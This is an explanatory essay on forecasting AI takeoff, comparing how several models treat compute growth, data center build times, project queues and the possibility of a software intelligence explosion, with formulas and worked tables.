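*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) sets in advance how much compute and how many human researchers the leading company will have at each date. It then simulates how AI takes over AI research, starting with coding and moving on to the choice of experiments. The forecasters now expect compute and the number of researchers to grow more slowly than they previously expected, which made their date for superhuman coding about a year later.

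A forecaster can account for build times when drawing a fixed path for compute, but nothing that happens in the simulation can change the path afterwards. If AI automates coding early and revenue surges, the company still gets no extra compute, which is realistic for about two years but less so after that.

The research organization METR, which measures what AI systems can do, also takes compute and human labor as given in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). In its model, people work only on the tasks AI can't yet do. Once AI does 90% of the tasks, the same researchers can put ten times as much labor into each remaining task, but this doesn't give them any more chips.

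In Tom Davidson's compute-centric takeoff model, AI gradually automates software and hardware research. AI progress can therefore improve chip designs, but the new chips still have to be manufactured and installed in data centers before they help. The model first predicted human-level AI in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson expected, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that updating those inputs moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

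Several 2026 papers build on the AI Futures Project's scenarios. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) uses the project's takeoff, which lasts 18 months at full speed, and assumes that compute doubles every six months whatever the company does. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so it doubles each year even before better models help. A company that starts a year late can then match the original pace of research with an eighth of its compute instead of half. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses the same path to ask whether customers or research should give up compute for safety work.

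Doubling every six months means growing fourfold a year, well above the 2.5-fold a year that Epoch AI finds for new computing power worldwide. One company's computing power can grow faster than the world's for a while if the company takes a larger share. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. If those five started a takeoff with half and grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold a year, they would need all of it after about 18 months. So Gan's path is possible for a short takeoff, but the whole industry couldn't follow it for much longer.

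The assumption has a large effect on the results of *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which studies a pause in AI development agreed between two countries. Because compute keeps growing during the pause, a country that secretly resumed research would catch up faster the longer the pause had lasted. In the paper's example, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch up if it resumed at the start of the pause, but under six months if it resumed two years later. The agreement in this example stops being sustainable after about 19 months.

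Build times support the assumption for roughly the first two years, because data centers ordered before the pause would keep opening. Growth after that would depend on orders placed during the pause, when companies could use new compute to serve customers but not to train better models. They might well order less, which would make a long agreement easier to sustain than the example suggests.

### GATE's rising cost for fast expansion

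*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of automation, lets the amount of compute respond to events, but at a cost. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption and investment, including investment in compute. More compute automates more work, which raises output and leaves more to invest.

Each unit of compute costs more when the planner expands faster. If the planner adds a fraction x of the existing stock per year, the average cost of a unit, relative to very slow expansion, is

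Cost multiple = ((1 + ax)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ × a × x)

The exponent χ sets how steeply costs rise. Its default value is 4, and users can choose anything from 3 to 5. The timescale a is two years by default, with a range of one to four. Epoch AI took the two years from a study of 635 chip factories, which needed between 1.6 and 2.2 years on average, depending on the region, to go from construction to production. The default values give:

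| Compute added per year, as a share of the stock | Cost multiple |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 3.8 |
| 100% | 10 |
| 200% | 39 |

The two years in this formula determine how fast the stock of compute can grow before costs climb, but they don't delay its use, because compute is available as soon as the planner pays for it. GATE also has no separate training runs, because new compute adds continuously to the largest one. Epoch AI defends this by arguing that when training budgets grow exponentially, the latest additions make up most of the total.

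Under these assumptions, the optimal AI investment in GATE is $25 trillion in 2025, about a quarter of world output. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, explain that the world pays workers about $50 trillion a year, so automating their work sooner would justify enormous spending. They can't fully explain why companies spend so much less. When they added uncertainty about how much work AI could automate and reduced the returns to research, the optimal investment fell from 24% of world output to 15%, still far above actual spending.

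The missing wait may be part of the explanation, although Potlogea and Ho don't list it. Suppose the world's AI compute was worth $500 billion and the planner spent the whole $25 trillion on more. At the default penalty, the planner would get only about $870 billion worth of compute, but all of it would arrive that year. With a real two-year wait, none would arrive that year, however much the planner spent.

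The penalty is also too high for planned growth. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, and with GATE's assumption that 30% of chips are retired each year, the formula gives a cost multiple of about 15. But GATE's ordinary price is based on what buyers paid for Nvidia's H100 chips during a period of very fast growth. Suppliers could keep up partly because customers had ordered ahead. A firm can avoid a wait by ordering two years early, but GATE applies the penalty even to fast growth that everyone expected.

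### A queue of projects, and a sudden doubling of revenue

A queue comes closest to how companies actually get compute. The forecaster lists the projects under way, with a size and a range of opening dates for each, and calculates:

Expected compute at a date = compute running now − retired chips + sum of (project size × chance it is open by then)

Forecasters can estimate the chances from builders' past record of opening on time. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, takes a similar approach to a single site. It calculates that the 400,000 to 500,000 chips planned for Stargate Abilene in 2026 could train a model with about 4 × 10²⁷ calculations, some 200 times as many as GPT-4 took. That forecast is for the full site. Training can start before a site is complete, as GPT-6 Astra probably shows, so a forecaster should allow for that too.

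To see how the three treatments differ, suppose the example firm has 100 units of compute and has ordered enough to expand its compute 1.5-fold a year. Its revenue unexpectedly doubles today, and from now on it spends twice as much on new compute as it had planned. The build takes 24 months, and for simplicity, no chips wear out. The rising-cost column uses GATE's default values.

| Months from today | Fixed path | Rising cost | Queue |
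|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 150 | 173 | 150 |
| 24 | 225 | 289 | 225 |
| 36 | 338 | 473 | 450 |

The rising-cost and queue models give similar totals after three years, but the rising-cost model puts much of the increase too early. In the queue model, the firm has no extra long-term capacity for two years. Because of the firm's loop delay, the windfall earns its first return from a new model after 36 months.

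The firm can rent short-term compute in the meantime. This could matter a great deal in a forecast of one company, because others use most of the world's AI compute. It changes little in a forecast of the whole industry, since other users can't use the chips the firm rents.

A cut in spending takes just as long to have its main effect. If the firm halves its new orders today, it still has 150 units after one year and 225 after two. Growth slows in the third year, which ends with 281 units instead of 338. The first model trained on less compute than planned would come out about 30 months after the cut. A forecaster who lowered their forecast of AI progress as soon as AI stocks fell would therefore be too early, unless the fall also stopped projects already under way.

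Planned computing capacity can be cut somewhat faster than it can be increased. A lender can withdraw, or a company can cancel a contract before construction starts, but adding a data center takes about two years from the order. The forecaster should therefore mark which projects have financing, power and equipment, and give the others a lower chance of opening.

Existing orders also make the near future easier to predict. Whether the firm halves its orders, doubles them or does something in between, it will have 225 units of compute after two years, unless projects are late or canceled. After three years, it could have anywhere from 281 to 450 units. For later years, forecasters have to estimate future orders using revenue, financing and the delay equation.

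### Slower compute growth and longer tasks

A compute forecast has to be converted into a forecast of what AI can do. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) does this for METR's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

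They estimated OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025 using its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, which required guessing which chips OpenAI used and what it paid for them. Compute and time horizon both grew at steady, nearly equal rates.

Their derivation starts with a time horizon Y that depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A. Algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute E:

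dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A larger β means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a larger λ means that extra experiments help more. When E grows steadily, A settles into growing λ/β times as fast. Because Y and compute have both grown steadily, Y must also rise as a fixed power γ of A × C. If training and experiments keep the same shares of compute, then

Growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

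If compute growth halves, the time horizon also grows half as fast, so a seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months. Adding human researchers to the model barely changes this. If their number keeps growing as before, the growth rate of the time horizon falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the assumption about γ by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms, so differences in their time horizons should come from compute. A single value of γ explained about 91% of the remaining variation, and 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently the developers had used their training compute. This is decent support for the assumption, but it comes from only two families, and the gains seemed to shrink slightly for the largest models.

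Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. They forecast that AI will complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 as the old trend implies. Reaching 80% reliability on those tasks is delayed by seven years. The delay is greater for longer tasks and higher reliability because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown starts. If the gains from compute shrink at larger scales, the delays are longer still, and AI reaches 50% reliability on one-week tasks seven years late instead of two.

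Those delays may be too long. OpenAI has since presented larger spending plans. Growth in the time horizon has also sped up, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives a recent doubling time of about four months. Yet OpenAI's computing capacity grew at about the same rate in 2024 and 2025, roughly tripling each year. This may be because companies rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, which they can't keep doing at the same pace. Still, it shows that growth in the time horizon can speed up for several years without compute growing correspondingly faster.

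Whitfill and colleagues leave out the time between getting compute and releasing a model trained on it. Adding the example firm's six months would delay the effect of a compute slowdown on its models by six months, but wouldn't make the slowdown larger.

### Improving software on existing chips

The main objection to centering a takeoff forecast on build times is that there could be a software intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps improving itself on existing chips. This feedback loop wouldn't have to wait for electrical transformers or building permits.

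AI systems already get more out of the same hardware. Epoch AI finds that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, so agent capacity per unit of compute rose about 1.8-fold.

Davidson and Houlden simulated the loop in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, holding the compute for experiments constant. They expect full automation of AI research to make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. They estimate about a 60% chance that progress then keeps accelerating, at least at first.

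The usual reply is that however many researchers there are, they need compute to test their ideas. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario with a very fast takeoff, allocates 35% of the leading company's compute to experiments and only 5% to 10% to running the AI researchers. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* describes a July 2026 report on another limit, which is that even millions of automated researchers can't do all their work in parallel. This could delay runaway progress after AI has taken over research.

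Whitfill and colleagues go furthest by assuming that only compute limits algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out a software explosion from the start, so their results can't count as evidence against one. GATE nearly rules one out too, because software in the model can improve a hundredfold in a year only if the economy grows absurdly fast, such as by more than 1,000% a year.

A version of the algorithm equation with both researchers and compute shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose AI does all the research, so that the amount of research labor rises in proportion to A, while compute stays fixed. If labor contributes a share α of the research input, progress accelerates when

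α × λ/β > 1

Whitfill and colleagues cite estimates for OpenAI of 0.67 for α and 0.95 for λ/β. The GATE paper uses 1.25 for λ/β, from studies of fields such as computer vision and chess.

| Estimate of λ/β | If only labor matters (α = 1) | If compute contributes a third (α = 0.67) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95, progress slows | 0.64, progress slows |
| 1.25 | 1.25, progress accelerates | 0.84, progress slows |

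With the higher estimate, the answer depends entirely on whether experiments need compute. These estimates are all uncertain and come from a time when people did the research. AIs doing the research might choose better experiments or work on problems that need fewer experiments, and either would make acceleration more likely.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* relies heavily on improvement in choosing experiments. In its median case, if only this skill improved, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling would take less time than the last, so progress would accelerate without more compute. When the forecasters added experiment compute to their model, which had previously counted only labor, their date for superhuman coding became about a year later.

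A forecast should therefore include both possibilities. If software progress slows without more compute, the queue of new data centers largely sets the pace of takeoff. If software progress accelerates without more compute, takeoff could be over before any data center ordered during it is finished, even if retraining slows it down. For example, if data centers take 24 months to build, all the compute available during an 18-month takeoff comes from orders placed at least six months before the takeoff began. Build times would fix how much compute was available for such a takeoff, but they would not prevent it.

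### Whether AI could build data centers faster

AI might also shorten build times, but there is little evidence on this yet, and the AI Futures model leaves it out. Eli Lifland, one of the model's forecasters, thinks automating hardware production takes longer than automating software research but might make a substantial difference within a year. Partly for this reason, Lifland puts the chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence in under three years at 60%, above the model's 43%, based on judgment rather than construction data.

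The example data center takes 6 months for permits, 15 for construction and 3 for connection and testing. If robots halved the last two stages, they would finish the building after 13.5 months and then wait until month 20 for the transformer. The compute would start up after 21.5 months instead of 24. If automated factories also delivered the transformer and chips in time, it would start up after 15 months.

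Saving those nine months would shorten the firm's loop delay for a new model from 36 months to 27. With the same return as before and no losses, the delay equation then gives growth of 1.64-fold a year, up from 1.53-fold. Permits would then take 40% of the build time. AI could prepare applications faster, but regulators, courts and neighbors might still want months to consider them. Someone would also have to make the robots first, probably in factories that have their own waiting lists for equipment.

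Better chips could help sooner than faster construction. If AI designed a chip that did more work with the same electricity, a company could install it in an existing building and avoid the wait for permits and power. The company would still have to wait for a factory to make the chips, and a big enough order would need a new factory.
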